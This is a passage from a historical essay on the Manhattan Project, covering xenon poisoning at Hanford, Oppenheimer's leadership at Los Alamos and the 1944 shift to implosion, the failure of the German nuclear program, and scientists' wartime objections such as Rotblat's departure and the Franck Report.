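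The pair was iodine-135 and xenon-135. Fission produces iodine-135, half of which decays into xenon-135 in a little under seven hours. Xenon-135 absorbs slow neutrons several thousand times as readily as uranium-235 does. As it built up in the reactor, it absorbed so many neutrons that the chain reaction stopped. Half of the remaining xenon decayed about every nine hours, and once enough had decayed, the reactor could restart and produce more xenon.

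The engineers could overcome the xenon's absorption of neutrons by adding fuel. A larger loaded region loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, leaving more to offset those the xenon absorbs. B Reactor had room for the fuel because DuPont had put in many more tubes than the design seemed to need. In September 1943 the parties still described a reactor with about 1,500 tubes, but the finished reactor had 2,004, according to the National Park Service's *Hanford B Reactor Virtual Tour*. The introduction to the Nuclear Museum's *George Graves's Interview* puts the extra fuel at only ten percent. That does not match a one-third increase in tubes, although the figure may refer to the fuel rather than the spaces for it.

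George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant, had insisted on the extra tubes. Some scientists objected that DuPont was being too cautious. Each tube also needed its own supply of high-pressure cooling water. A DuPont colleague wrote a poem about Graves demanding "stuff to spare" in case the "longhairs", meaning the physicists, had missed something. In the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*, Greenewalt calls the extra capacity "the thing that saved us".

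Wheeler, a physicist, had warned that fission products might poison the reaction, although the episode has become a story about practical engineers who knew better than the physicists. The Nuclear Museum credits Wheeler with urging Graves to add the tubes. The 1943 memorandum also named poisoning as a possible cause of failure, but nobody knew how strong the effect would be. The pilot reactor was little help because xenon builds up with power, and the reactor ran at far too low a power for the problem to stand out.

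Accounts also differ about who solved it. The Los Alamos Daily Post credits scientists led by Fermi, who worked through the night. Dale Babcock, a DuPont scientist on one of the three teams testing possible causes, told the Nuclear Museum that his team would have found the answer by sundown, but that Wheeler found it in about fifteen minutes. Babcock's version is fairly convincing because he had no obvious reason to flatter Wheeler.

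Babcock thought that without the extra tubes, the reactors could not have produced plutonium at the planned rate of 250 grams a day each. Others have claimed that the B reactor would not have worked at all. Babcock's version fits the physics better, since a reactor running at low power makes less xenon and could probably have kept going. But if B had produced only a small fraction of its planned output, there would have been no plutonium bomb by August 1945.

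### What each side supplied

The uranium fuel shows how the government, the university and the company divided the work. According to DuPont's *The Metal Fabrication Program* (1945), the Army bought all the uranium, and its value never appeared in Hanford's cost records. The Chicago laboratory set the basic design of the slugs and advised on safety. DuPont hired the factories that shaped the metal, planned their schedules, inspected the work, and developed a way to seal each slug in aluminum. Because of secrecy, suppliers had to accept orders before anyone told them about the hazards, so DuPont's lawyers concluded that the company was legally and morally responsible for protecting the suppliers' workers. The government reimbursed the cost of masks, ventilation and medical examinations.

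The government supplied the money, land, uranium and priority ratings for the plant. It also paid for the research, accepted the liability and was the only customer. DuPont made several thousand decisions about pumps, pipes, welds and schedules, and it had an experienced organization that could make them quickly. Groves could not have assembled that organization by hiring engineers one at a time, as the Chicago scientists had proposed.

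DuPont had not invented the process or invested its own capital in the plant. The government owned the reactors, the plutonium and the patents, so when DuPont withdrew in 1946, it could hand the entire operation to General Electric.

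## Los Alamos: Oppenheimer and the reorganization of 1944

DuPont had been designing factories for decades before it worked on Hanford, but no company had ever designed an atomic bomb, so Groves had to set up a new laboratory to do it. He chose J. Robert Oppenheimer, a 38-year-old theoretical physicist from Berkeley who had never run a large organization, to direct it.

### An unlikely director

The physicists wanted a single laboratory because research spread across many sites had proved hard to coordinate. In early 1942 the theorist Gregory Breit directed research on fast neutrons, the kind that drive a bomb, and he kept the work compartmentalized at universities around the country. Breit resigned, and in June Compton gave the job to Oppenheimer. *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin 2000), a sociological study of his leadership, describes how the physicist John Manley spent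 that summer traveling between the sites to coordinate the research and carry results to Oppenheimer's group. Manley and Oppenheimer soon agreed with Compton and Conant that the project should not be run this way. Oppenheimer suggested Los Alamos, a mesa in northern New Mexico near a ranch where he had spent boyhood holidays.

Groves recalls in his memoir that nobody he talked to showed much enthusiasm for Oppenheimer as director (passage reprinted in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind*, 2025). The heads of the project's laboratories at Berkeley, Columbia and Chicago all had Nobel Prizes, and many scientists thought the head of the bomb laboratory should have one too. Gosling also mentions concern about Oppenheimer's left-wing sympathies. Isidor Rabi, a physicist at the radar laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), remembered him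 as an impractical man in scuffed shoes who "didn't know anything about equipment". One friend reportedly said he couldn't run a hamburger stand.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, drawing on a biography of Oppenheimer, claims that none of this mattered once Groves had met him. Groves, however, recalled that he was confident Oppenheimer could handle the theory but had no idea how he would manage experiments or administration. Thorpe and Shapin conclude that Groves couldn't find anyone better, which sounds right, since Lawrence and Compton already had large programs to run and Oppenheimer knew as much about the physics of the bomb as anybody. As a precaution, Groves insisted that Oppenheimer have an industrial scientist as his deputy to look after the administration. The deputy, Edward Condon of Westinghouse, resigned in April 1943, leaving Oppenheimer to do both jobs.

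The early signs of Oppenheimer's ability as an organizer were poor. In December 1942 he showed Samuel Allison, a physicist from Chicago, an organization chart for a hundred people. Allison felt that something was wrong with it and asked, more or less at random, where the shipping clerks were. Oppenheimer replied that they were not going to ship anything. The following March, Manley and Robert Wilson, a young experimental physicist, nagged Oppenheimer all day to decide who would be in charge of what, until he lost his temper and swore at them. They decided to take more of the initiative themselves. That summer Oppenheimer told the nuclear physicist Robert Bacher that he could not go on with the job. Bacher answered that Oppenheimer had no alternative, because nobody else could do it.

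### A civilian laboratory on an Army post

Groves wanted the senior scientists to join the Army as officers, and Oppenheimer liked the idea. He went to the Presidio, an Army base in San Francisco, to begin enrolling as a lieutenant colonel and took the physical. According to Thorpe and Shapin, one biographer of Groves thinks Oppenheimer's willingness to join may have decided his appointment.

Rabi and Bacher learned in January 1943 that Oppenheimer had already agreed to military control, and they were horrified. They knew the military from their work on radar, and they thought a scientist would not feel free to tell a superior officer that he was wrong. Oppenheimer also passed on to Conant their objections that a staff divided between soldiers and civilians would quarrel, and that if the Army gave an order on a technical question, the whole laboratory would have to follow it. Rabi and Bacher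 threatened to have nothing to do with the laboratory, and Oppenheimer warned Conant that many others would back out as well.

Conant and Groves gave way, but only for the time being. In their letter setting out the director's duties, they planned for the laboratory to become a military installation once it moved from research to large-scale ordnance work and dangerous materials. Bacher's letter accepting his post also contained his resignation, effective the day the laboratory became a military installation. The change never happened, even though by 1945 the laboratory was doing the work Conant and Groves had described. Groves later blamed Rabi's stand for many of his troubles there.

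The University of California held the contract to operate the laboratory but did little beyond business management and procurement. Los Alamos had two heads, Oppenheimer and an Army post commander, and both reported to Groves. An outer fence enclosed the Army post, including the town, and an inner fence enclosed the Technical Area, where Oppenheimer was nominally in charge. But Groves also supervised the technical program closely, by telephone, teletype and frequent visits.

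The laboratory filled up with soldiers anyway. The Army created a Special Engineer Detachment for enlisted men with technical training, and by May 1945 they made up about half of a workforce of just over 2,200. They took their daily orders from civilian group leaders. Groves once tried to put junior officers in charge of those who worked with explosives. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist who ran that work, objected that the officers would know no more than some of the men under them and that divided authority would slow progress, and he appears to have won. The detachment's commander abolished compulsory reveille and exercises. Rabi and Bacher had therefore secured civilian control over the work, which mattered more than keeping the staff out of uniform.

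### Divisions, boards and the Colloquium

In April 1943, as the laboratory was getting started, experiments had not fully confirmed that a bomb was possible. According to *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the laboratory's official history, physicists had measured how many neutrons were released when slow neutrons caused fission, but not when fast neutrons did. Successive fissions might also follow each other more slowly than physicists had assumed. An unfavorable result on either point was extremely unlikely, but it could have ruled out an efficient explosion.

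Groves sent Warren Lewis, who had led the reviews of the production plants, to evaluate the program. Lewis's committee recommended adding an engineering division to work with the physicists, and the laboratory settled into four divisions. Hans Bethe led theoretical physics, Bacher experimental physics, Joseph Kennedy chemistry and metallurgy, and Navy Captain William Parsons ordnance. Within the divisions, groups and sections of five to ten people each worked on one problem.

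At the top, a Governing Board of division leaders and senior administrators began by advising Oppenheimer and ended up making policy. It dealt with matters ranging from the priority of different bomb designs to salary scales. In June 1944, Oppenheimer split it into a technical board and an administrative board. A Coordinating Council brought in the group leaders, who were closer to the daily work. All scientifically qualified staff could attend the weekly Colloquium, where they heard reports from other parts of the laboratory and could make suggestions about work outside their own fields.

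Bethe proposed the Colloquium in May 1943, and Edward Teller, another theorist, organized it. It went against Groves's policy of compartmentalization. Officials reasoned that Los Alamos was isolated enough to count as a single compartment, which received information from the other sites but sent none out. Even so, Oppenheimer's review of the whole program at the first meeting disturbed Groves. They compromised by admitting only people with scientific degrees, which kept out most of the enlisted men and civilian technicians. Discussion of other sites had to have some connection with the work at Los Alamos, and Teller complained that this rule was vague.

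Most of the participants whom Thorpe and Shapin quote valued this openness for its effect on morale, although people often credit it with speeding up the bomb. David Hawkins, a philosopher who worked in the laboratory's administration and wrote its official history, thought the Colloquium was less a source of information than a way to maintain a sense of common effort. Groves said much the same. The physicist Victor Weisskopf recalled that the Coordinating Council gave people the feeling of knowing what was going on, and thought this mattered even if it was an illusion. Weisskopf and Bethe also believed that scientists needed the whole picture to be creative or to contribute fully. That is plausible, but hardly anyone in Thorpe and Shapin's large collection of testimony names a technical idea that came out of a colloquium.

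The laboratory also fragmented as it grew, despite free discussion. By November 1943 Oppenheimer was telling the board that relations between divisions had become a problem because the laboratory was so complicated. A committee set up that month to communicate with other sites was soon also trying to improve communication inside Los Alamos.

### Why the plutonium gun failed

The laboratory first chose a gun design, which would fire one piece of fissile material into another so that together they exceeded the critical mass. Engineers had long experience with guns. Most of the effort went into a plutonium version, because plutonium was less familiar than uranium and the designers expected that a successful plutonium gun would need only minor changes to work with uranium. A small group worked on implosion, which Lenfle describes as the backup. A still smaller group studied a fusion bomb, which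 nobody expected to have ready during the war.

A gun-type bomb works only if the chain reaction starts after the two pieces are together. If a stray neutron starts it while they are still closing, the material heats up and blows itself apart, releasing little energy, which physicists call a fizzle. Some heavy nuclei split without being hit, releasing neutrons. The rate of this "spontaneous fission" determines how quickly the pieces have to come together.

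For the first year, the only plutonium available came from Berkeley's cyclotron, a particle accelerator, in amounts too small to see. In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first samples from the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge. They fissioned spontaneously five times as often as the cyclotron plutonium. The physicists kept measuring until July and got the same result.

The cause was a heavier isotope, plutonium-240, which undergoes spontaneous fission far more often than plutonium-239. It forms when some of the plutonium-239 in a reactor absorbs another neutron before operators remove the fuel. Hanford's reactors would expose their fuel to many more neutrons than the pilot reactor did, so their plutonium would contain a higher proportion of plutonium-240.

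By modern figures, a kilogram of plutonium-240 gives off about a million neutrons a second. A six-kilogram core that is 1 percent plutonium-240 contains 60 grams of it, which give off about 60,000. If a gun takes a thousandth of a second to finish bringing the pieces together after a chain reaction becomes possible, about 60 neutrons will appear in that time, and any of them might start the reaction early. With a gun five times as fast, there would still be about 12. If an implosion takes five-millionths of a second, the average is only 0.3, so usually there would be none.

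Removing the plutonium-240 would have required another plant something like Oak Ridge's, to separate isotopes that differ by one neutron instead of three, as in uranium. In July 1944 Groves and Oppenheimer gave up on the plutonium gun. The first Hanford reactor was two months from starting up, and the government was committed to making plutonium without a workable design for a bomb that used it. The uranium gun still looked sound, because uranium-235 seldom fissions spontaneously, but Oak Ridge was producing very little of it.

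### Rebuilding the laboratory around implosion

Tolman had suggested implosion in 1942, but few people had taken much interest. Its prospects had improved since then, partly because of suggestions the mathematician John von Neumann made in autumn 1943, but in the summer of 1944 some scientists still doubted that it could work. The explosives had to squeeze the core evenly from every side, which nobody had ever done. This was mainly a problem in hydrodynamics, the study of how fluids move (metal flows like a fluid under such pressure), but most physicists at Los Alamos had specialized in nuclear physics.

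According to Lenfle, Oppenheimer moved the laboratory's people and equipment to implosion in two weeks. He could do this partly because the uranium gun was well advanced and needed fewer of them. Gosling dates the reorganization to July, while Thorpe and Shapin date it to August, probably because Oppenheimer planned it in one month and the new divisions started work in the next. The main divisions after the reorganization were:

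| Division | Head | Work |
|---|---|---|
| G ("gadget") | Robert Bacher | Implosion experiments and design of the bomb |
| X (explosives) | George Kistiakowsky | Explosive components for implosion |
| O (ordnance) | William Parsons | The uranium gun, and preparing both bombs for use |
| T (theoretical) | Hans Bethe | Calculations |
| R (research) | Robert Wilson | Nuclear measurements, including those for the gun |
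| Chemistry and Metallurgy | Joseph Kennedy | Purifying and shaping uranium and plutonium |

The G and X divisions were new. Bacher brought people to G from his old experimental physics division, and Kistiakowsky took many of his people for X from Parsons. Conant had recommended Kistiakowsky to Oppenheimer as the country's leading civilian expert on explosives. By July 1945, X had sixteen groups and about a fifth of the laboratory's staff, and G and X together had almost 35 percent.

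Los Alamos kept outgrowing its plans. Oppenheimer first guessed that perhaps six scientists could do the job, or several hundred people including support staff. About 3,500 people lived there at the end of 1943, 5,675 a year later, and around 8,750 by June 1945. The post commander who arrived in early 1945 complained that he could not find a meaningful organization chart.

Deadlines became stricter as the design took shape. Parsons pressed Oppenheimer for a committee that could enforce schedules and design decisions, made up of "ruthless, brutal people" with a mandate to crush opposition. In March 1945 Oppenheimer set up the Cowpuncher Committee, named for its job of "riding herd" on the implosion program, with Allison as chairman.

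### Experimenting without a theory

In *Experimenting in the Unknown* (2019), the management researchers Gillier and Lenfle use the implosion work to examine the advice in Stefan Thomke's book *Experimentation Matters* on how companies should organize experiments. They argue that Los Alamos lacked much of what such advice takes for granted. It had no theory of implosion to test, its instruments were inadequate, and it had to create the organization as it went along.

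According to Gillier's summary of the paper, the first implosion tests were run simply to see what happened, whereas experimenters usually design a test to decide between competing explanations. The results of a crude test suggested both changes to the next test and ideas for the theory, and it was nearly impossible to tell which came first.

After the reorganization, the laboratory ran seven experimental programs in parallel, partly because implosions were hard to measure. An implosion lasts only millionths of a second and happens inside an opaque mass of metal and explosive, so X-rays, high-speed photography, magnetic measurements and electrical contacts could each record only part of it. If several methods agreed, the physicists had some reason to trust the results.

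In an earlier version with the same title, Gillier and Lenfle (2015) judged Thomke's principles badly suited to experiments of this kind. By 2019 they instead discussed where the principles stop applying and added five of their own, which seems easier to defend. The implosion work shows that a team can learn how to build a working device without starting from a theory. But Los Alamos could afford seven ways of observing the same event, and a company with a normal budget would have to choose among them.

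Oppenheimer's team probably fixed the design of the plutonium bomb on 28 February 1945, four and a half months before the test. Groves disliked the idea of a test because it would use up a plutonium core, which held more than a third of all the plutonium that had reached Los Alamos by mid-July. He reluctantly agreed to one because so much about the device was still uncertain. The uranium bomb was dropped on Hiroshima without a full test because its designers were confident in the gun mechanism and Oak Ridge had produced barely enough uranium for one bomb.

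The physicist Kenneth Bainbridge directed the Trinity test. The title of Seyl (2026), *The greatest unknown was how much energy would be released*, suggests that the physicists were least sure about the size of the explosion, so they had to prepare instruments without being able to predict it well. The bomb worked on 16 July 1945, less than a year after the reorganization and 24 days before the United States used the same design at Nagasaki.

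### Oppenheimer's charisma

Many of the physicists gave Oppenheimer much of the credit. Bethe said that nobody else in the laboratory knew nearly as much about what was going on there. Weisskopf thought Oppenheimer contributed more by turning up whenever something important was happening than through his own ideas. Even Teller, who testified against him at a government security hearing in 1954, later attributed the laboratory's success to Oppenheimer's "brilliance, enthusiasm and charisma".

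The German sociologist Max Weber used the word "charisma" for authority that rests on followers' belief in a leader's extraordinary personal gifts. He contrasted it with the authority of rules and offices, and expected it to decline as bureaucracies spread. Thorpe and Shapin argue that it arose at Los Alamos, a large technical organization run by the Army, because people there did not agree on whether the laboratory was a military base, a university or an industrial engineering project. Many were unsure, and those who felt sure had to work with others who were just as sure of a different answer, so the normal rules of behavior were always open to dispute. The scientists wanted somebody to defend the university version to Groves, and Oppenheimer was the only person in a position to do it, so they pushed him into that role and came to admire him for it.

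The best evidence for this is how much he changed. At the start of 1943 Oppenheimer was ready to put on a uniform. Later, when the Army's security officer complained that a young soldier had sat on his desk, Oppenheimer told him anybody in the laboratory could sit on anybody else's desk. Thorpe and Shapin also point out that he left enforcing schedules to people like Bacher, Parsons and Allison. The staff blamed others for the pressure while associating him with open discussion.

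Some colleagues did not find Oppenheimer charismatic. Seth Neddermeyer, who had led the early work on implosion, called him an intellectual snob, and Emilio Segrè found his displays of culture slightly ridiculous. The historian Thomas Hughes, whom Thorpe and Shapin cite, gives more weight to the Army engineers and industrial firms that already knew how to run large projects. Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* goes further and calls Groves the one indispensable man.

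Another problem is that, as far as Thorpe and Shapin can tell, everyone who called Oppenheimer charismatic did so after the bomb had worked. Security rules banned personal diaries at Los Alamos and restricted what people could write in letters, so almost no testimony survives from the time. Some of the praise dates from around the 1954 hearing, when his friends were defending his character. Thorpe and Shapin accept the stories as broadly true to wartime feeling because so many independent witnesses agree. That agreement is reasonable evidence of how the physicists felt about him, but much weaker evidence that the bomb would have come later under another director.

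Oppenheimer's contribution is hard to separate from that of the talented people around him because the obvious comparisons have flaws. Norris Bradbury replaced him in October 1945, but by then the war was over, and Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that Bethe left too, for Cornell. A better comparison is MIT's radar laboratory, which also gathered a large number of physicists under civilian management with wartime money. It succeeded under Lee DuBridge, who never became as famous, which suggests that talent and money can achieve a great deal under a less celebrated director. But the radar scientists started from devices that already worked, while nobody in July 1944 knew whether implosion would work.

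Wartime records would help more than further reminiscences in judging how much Oppenheimer mattered, because they can show who proposed what. On Thorpe and Shapin's evidence, the Colloquium was Bethe's idea, Rabi and Bacher kept the laboratory civilian, and Parsons wanted the committee that enforced deadlines. The strongest case for Oppenheimer's importance is the reorganization of 1944. It needed somebody who understood every part of the work and whom both Groves and the physicists trusted, and it took him two weeks. If minutes from that July showed that the division leaders disagreed about what to do and that he persuaded them, that would be good evidence that he made a difference. If they already agreed, another director could probably have carried out the reorganization too.

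The historian Silvan Schweber argues in *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2003) that Oppenheimer led well when a community already had a purpose but found it hard to devise one himself. Los Alamos suited him in that respect, because the government had set the laboratory's goal before he arrived, and the crisis of 1944 changed only the method.

Oppenheimer was also partly responsible for the gathering of talent, since he recruited many of the scientists himself. Letters explaining why they accepted or refused would show how much his personal appeal mattered compared with the fear of a German bomb or the promise of civilian control. Rabi, who did much to shape the laboratory, stayed at MIT and came only as a consultant.

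## The German program and the decision to carry on

The refugee physicists who first pressed for an American bomb feared that Germany would build one before anyone else. German chemists had discovered fission, and the German Army began working on it in 1939, nearly three years before the US Army did. Yet by the end of the war Germany had not even built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Germany is therefore the obvious comparison for anyone who credits the Manhattan Project's success to its organization, but the comparison is imperfect because Germany also lacked many things that better organization could not have supplied.

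### Divided leadership

Two German programs began in the same week of April 1939. The chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the War Office that fission might lead to very powerful explosives, and Army Ordnance gave the matter to Kurt Diebner, a physicist on its staff. Abraham Esau, who headed physics at the Reich Research Council under the Education Ministry, called his own conference. *Piles of piles* (Reed 2020) recounts that when war broke out that September, the Army ordered Esau's program to stop and took its uranium oxide.

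The Army then took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. The staff wanted Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate, as director, but the Army chose Diebner and made Heisenberg an adviser. Each man had his own group experimenting with reactors, Heisenberg's in Leipzig and Diebner's at an Army site at Gottow. In 1942 the project went back to Esau. Within months the president of the foundation that funded the Berlin institute told Esau that he, not Esau, would divide the research between the groups. Walther Gerlach replaced Esau in January 1944, on condition that he control all the money, but he still let the two groups work separately until the war was nearly over.

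The German program cost about 10 million marks, according to an estimate cited in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026). At the 1940 exchange rate that was $4 million, less than the Manhattan Project spent in two days in 1944. Historians usually put the number of scientists at well under a hundred, many of them part-time.

### The decision of 1942

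On 5 December 1941, as the German advance stalled outside Moscow, Army Ordnance told the institutes that it could justify uranium research only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future. Eleven days later it decided to cut its funding sharply and give up control. A formal review followed in February 1942, drawing on 140 secret reports. Its introduction praised plutonium as a possible explosive, but Popp and colleagues found that nobody had done any technical work on the idea.

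In June Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the munitions minister, that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no method of enriching uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some construction, including a bunker in Berlin for a large reactor. That same month Roosevelt approved the plan to move toward full-scale American plants.

Heisenberg does not seem to have wanted more. In 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. According to Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Heisenberg said there that in the spring of 1942 the scientists would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men. A sympathetic account, *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), describes him as very happy with the outcome, which spared him the choice between joining a bomb project and risking his life by refusing.

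Historians still argue about whether the Germans tried to build a bomb. Popp and colleagues say that the bomb program never began, so it did not fail. Walker thinks the answer depends on what "try" means. He says the state made no industrial effort, but the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. His claim about the scientists is difficult to accept as it stands, because German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and Heisenberg found time to bring out a book on cosmic rays.

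### What Germany had by 1945

The German figures below, and those for American reactor materials, come from Popp and colleagues.

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium metal | 13.7 metric tons made during the whole war | 100 metric tons in the Oak Ridge pilot reactor alone |
| Heavy water in the largest reactor using it | 1.4 metric tons | 6.3 metric tons |
| Reactors | None self-sustaining | Three at Hanford, nominally 250 megawatts each |
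| Enrichment | Experimental centrifuges | Three plants at Oak Ridge |
| Plutonium | None isolated | About 16 kilograms at Los Alamos by mid-July |

Heavy water is water made with a heavier isotope of hydrogen. The Germans wanted it as a moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. They got it from a plant in occupied Norway that made at most 180 kilograms a month. At that rate, filling the American heavy-water reactor would have taken almost three years.

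Even a working reactor of that kind would have left Germany far from a bomb. A reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt. The American heavy-water reactor ran at 0.3 megawatts, so it would have taken more than seventy years to make the six kilograms of plutonium in one bomb.

In the middle of 1942, though, Germany and the United States were roughly level in reactor physics. That summer or shortly before, Heisenberg's group in Leipzig and Fermi's in Chicago both built assemblies that multiplied neutrons but could not yet sustain a chain reaction. Most of the American lead developed after the United States decided to build factories and Germany decided against it.

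### The graphite story

The best-known explanation for the German failure is that the physicist Walther Bothe made a mistake about graphite. In January 1941 he measured how many neutrons it absorbs and concluded that it would not work as a moderator. Fermi used graphite successfully the following year. After the war Heisenberg blamed Bothe, saying that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the experiment.

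Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and redid the calculation. Bothe measured L, the typical distance that neutrons spread through the graphite before something absorbed them, and used the formula

absorption = 1 / (3 × N² × S × L²)

where N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume and S is the tendency of carbon to scatter neutrons. Physicists measure absorption and scattering in barns, a unit of area that represents how big a target a nucleus presents. Bothe took S to be 4 barns, but a modern simulation gives 4.9. Since S is on the bottom of the fraction, his answer for absorption came out too high, at 9.2 thousandths of a barn instead of 7.7. Fermi's team used nearly the same wrong value for S.

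The correction would hardly have made German graphite usable. A colleague of Heisenberg's had calculated that a reactor could not work if absorption exceeded 7.8 thousandths, so the corrected figure was right at the limit. The figure for the graphite Fermi eventually used was 4.1. The difference was mostly due to boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. American manufacturers made graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke they had found in Pennsylvania, but German imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940. The alternative was coke from coal, which contained more impurities and which the steel industry badly needed.

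Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, found the boron in Bothe's graphite a few months after the experiment, but Army Ordnance distributed reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned of the finding directly. Park and colleagues think better communication would not have mattered much, because Germany had no purer graphite to switch to. In the United States, once the physicists knew what they needed, the War Production Board took over the biggest manufacturer's capacity within a week.

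In 2020, Reed called Bothe's result an experimental error. In a 2026 paper, he, Popp and de Klerk accept the new finding and call the choice of heavy water correct. But they date that choice to May 1940, eight months before the measurement that supposedly settled it.

### How much organization explains

The bombing raids that disrupted the research came after the 1942 decision and so cannot explain it, but they did slow the work that continued. About a third of the Berlin institute moved to southern Germany in the summer of 1943, and at the end of January 1945 Gerlach evacuated the rest just as it was preparing its largest experiment. Norwegian saboteurs also damaged the heavy-water plant in February 1943 and sank a ferry carrying heavy water a year later. A German plant like Oak Ridge or Hanford would have been an easy target for bombers, unless the government had built it underground.

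Money was less of an obstacle to a German bomb than it seems. Germany spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, or $800 million at the 1940 rate, while Hanford and Los Alamos together cost $464 million. Some 60,000 prisoners and forced laborers worked on the V-2, and a third of them died. Popp and colleagues take 60,000 as the most workers that a German bomb project could have used. Hanford's construction force peaked at 45,000. Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach, but that Germany might just have managed a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started in earnest by mid-1940.

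Nobody in Germany had given the government a reason to start then. In March 1940 two refugees in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, explained in a short memorandum how a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 would work. The memorandum led to the British MAUD report, which persuaded Washington. German scientists produced nothing equivalent. Walker argues that by the summer of 1942 no one in Britain or America fully understood bomb physics either. But Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, points out that British and American reports had already covered critical mass, premature detonation and practical engineering.

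The expected length of the war probably mattered most. In 1940 Germany had just beaten France and saw no need for a new weapon. By the time it faced a long war, it had resources only for projects that would produce results soon. Heisenberg also thought that Germany's enemies probably could not build a bomb, so he had no reason to warn of a race. The Americans were frightened, and they expected the war to last long enough for a bomb to matter.

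So organization alone explains fairly little. Suppose Germany had appointed its own Groves in the summer of 1942, with the same authority. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans, with far more material and no air raids, did not test a bomb until that July. With one leader controlling all the uranium and heavy water, the Germans might well have had a small working reactor by 1944. But to get a bomb, they would have had to commit themselves two years earlier, before they had good evidence that it was possible.

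In the earlier, civilian part of the American effort, Bush had a way to get physicists to produce a costed proposal and to put it before the President. In Germany, the idea of a plutonium bomb stayed in the introduction to a report while control of the funding passed to different people.

### What the Allies believed

By 1942 Conant thought that only a German bomb could change the outcome of the war, according to a biography excerpted by the Nuclear Museum. In June of that year, Compton warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence to support this. He assumed that Heisenberg's colleagues were as capable as his own, which was prudent and also helped his case for speeding up the American work.

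Officials were doubting the German threat well before the Alsos mission of 1944, when Gosling says Allied fears ended. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a source at a German scientific publisher, had concluded that the German program was making no real progress. Groves replied in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but that he could not rely on this while definite possibilities remained. Stimson told House leaders in February that the country was probably in a race, but when he briefed senators in June, he spoke of the race in the past tense.

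In March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to a security officer about a newly published German paper on uranium. Taken at face value, the paper implied that the Germans did not understand something essential to the American program, but Oppenheimer warned that they might be feigning ignorance.

Groves had set up Alsos in 1943 to find out for certain how far the German program had got. Boris Pash, the officer who had reported on Oppenheimer's politics, commanded it, and the physicist Samuel Goudsmit led its scientists. They followed the armies into Italy and France, and in late November 1944 they reached Strasbourg, where Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues, had an office at the university. His papers gave the addresses of the main German institutes and showed how little they had achieved. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in any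 reasonable time. Groves apparently wanted to see the rest of the evidence. On 23 April 1945, Pash's troops captured Heisenberg's last reactor in a wine cellar at Haigerloch.

Work at Los Alamos did not slow down in those months. Most of the money had gone into plants that were only starting to produce, and the country was still at war with Japan. Groves also tried to limit who heard the news, so many of the scientists who had joined because of Germany may not have learned for some time that the danger had passed.

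### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, was one of those who did find out. He told his story in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), which the Nuclear Museum excerpts as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 he heard Groves remark at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He asked to go home and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

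The security staff first produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that much of it was invented. They still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so that his departure would not start an argument at Los Alamos. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. The biographer Andrew Brown thinks Rotblat was partly pushed out. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Brown argues that Groves was quarreling with the British over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris, and that James Chadwick, the head of the British team, found it easier to remove everyone who was not British. Rotblat had refused to give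 up his Polish nationality. Norris, Groves's biographer, adds that Rotblat stayed for eight months after the dinner. None of this shows that Rotblat's stated reason was false, and the news about Germany fits the date of his request to leave better than Groves's remark does.

Rotblat wrote that the reason he heard most often for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. He believed that most were content to let somebody else decide how their work was used. Robert Wilson, who led the research division, said decades later in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* that he could not understand why he had not stopped when Germany was defeated. He recalled that people were not thinking about stopping at the time.

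### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

The organized objections came from Chicago, where the laboratory had finished most of its wartime work and people had time to think about what came next. On 11 June 1945 a committee of seven under James Franck signed a report arguing that the United States could not keep its monopoly on atomic weapons for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

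Franck took the report to Washington the next day but did not get to see Stimson, and left it with an aide. Compton wrote in an attached note that the report did not consider the lives a quick end to the war might save. By then the Interim Committee, which Stimson had appointed to advise on atomic policy, had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. Its scientific panel, made up of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, reported on 16 June that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

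Szilard next tried a petition to the President, dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. He and 69 others at Chicago wrote that the danger of a German atomic attack had passed. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities. Oppenheimer did not allow the petition to circulate at Los Alamos.

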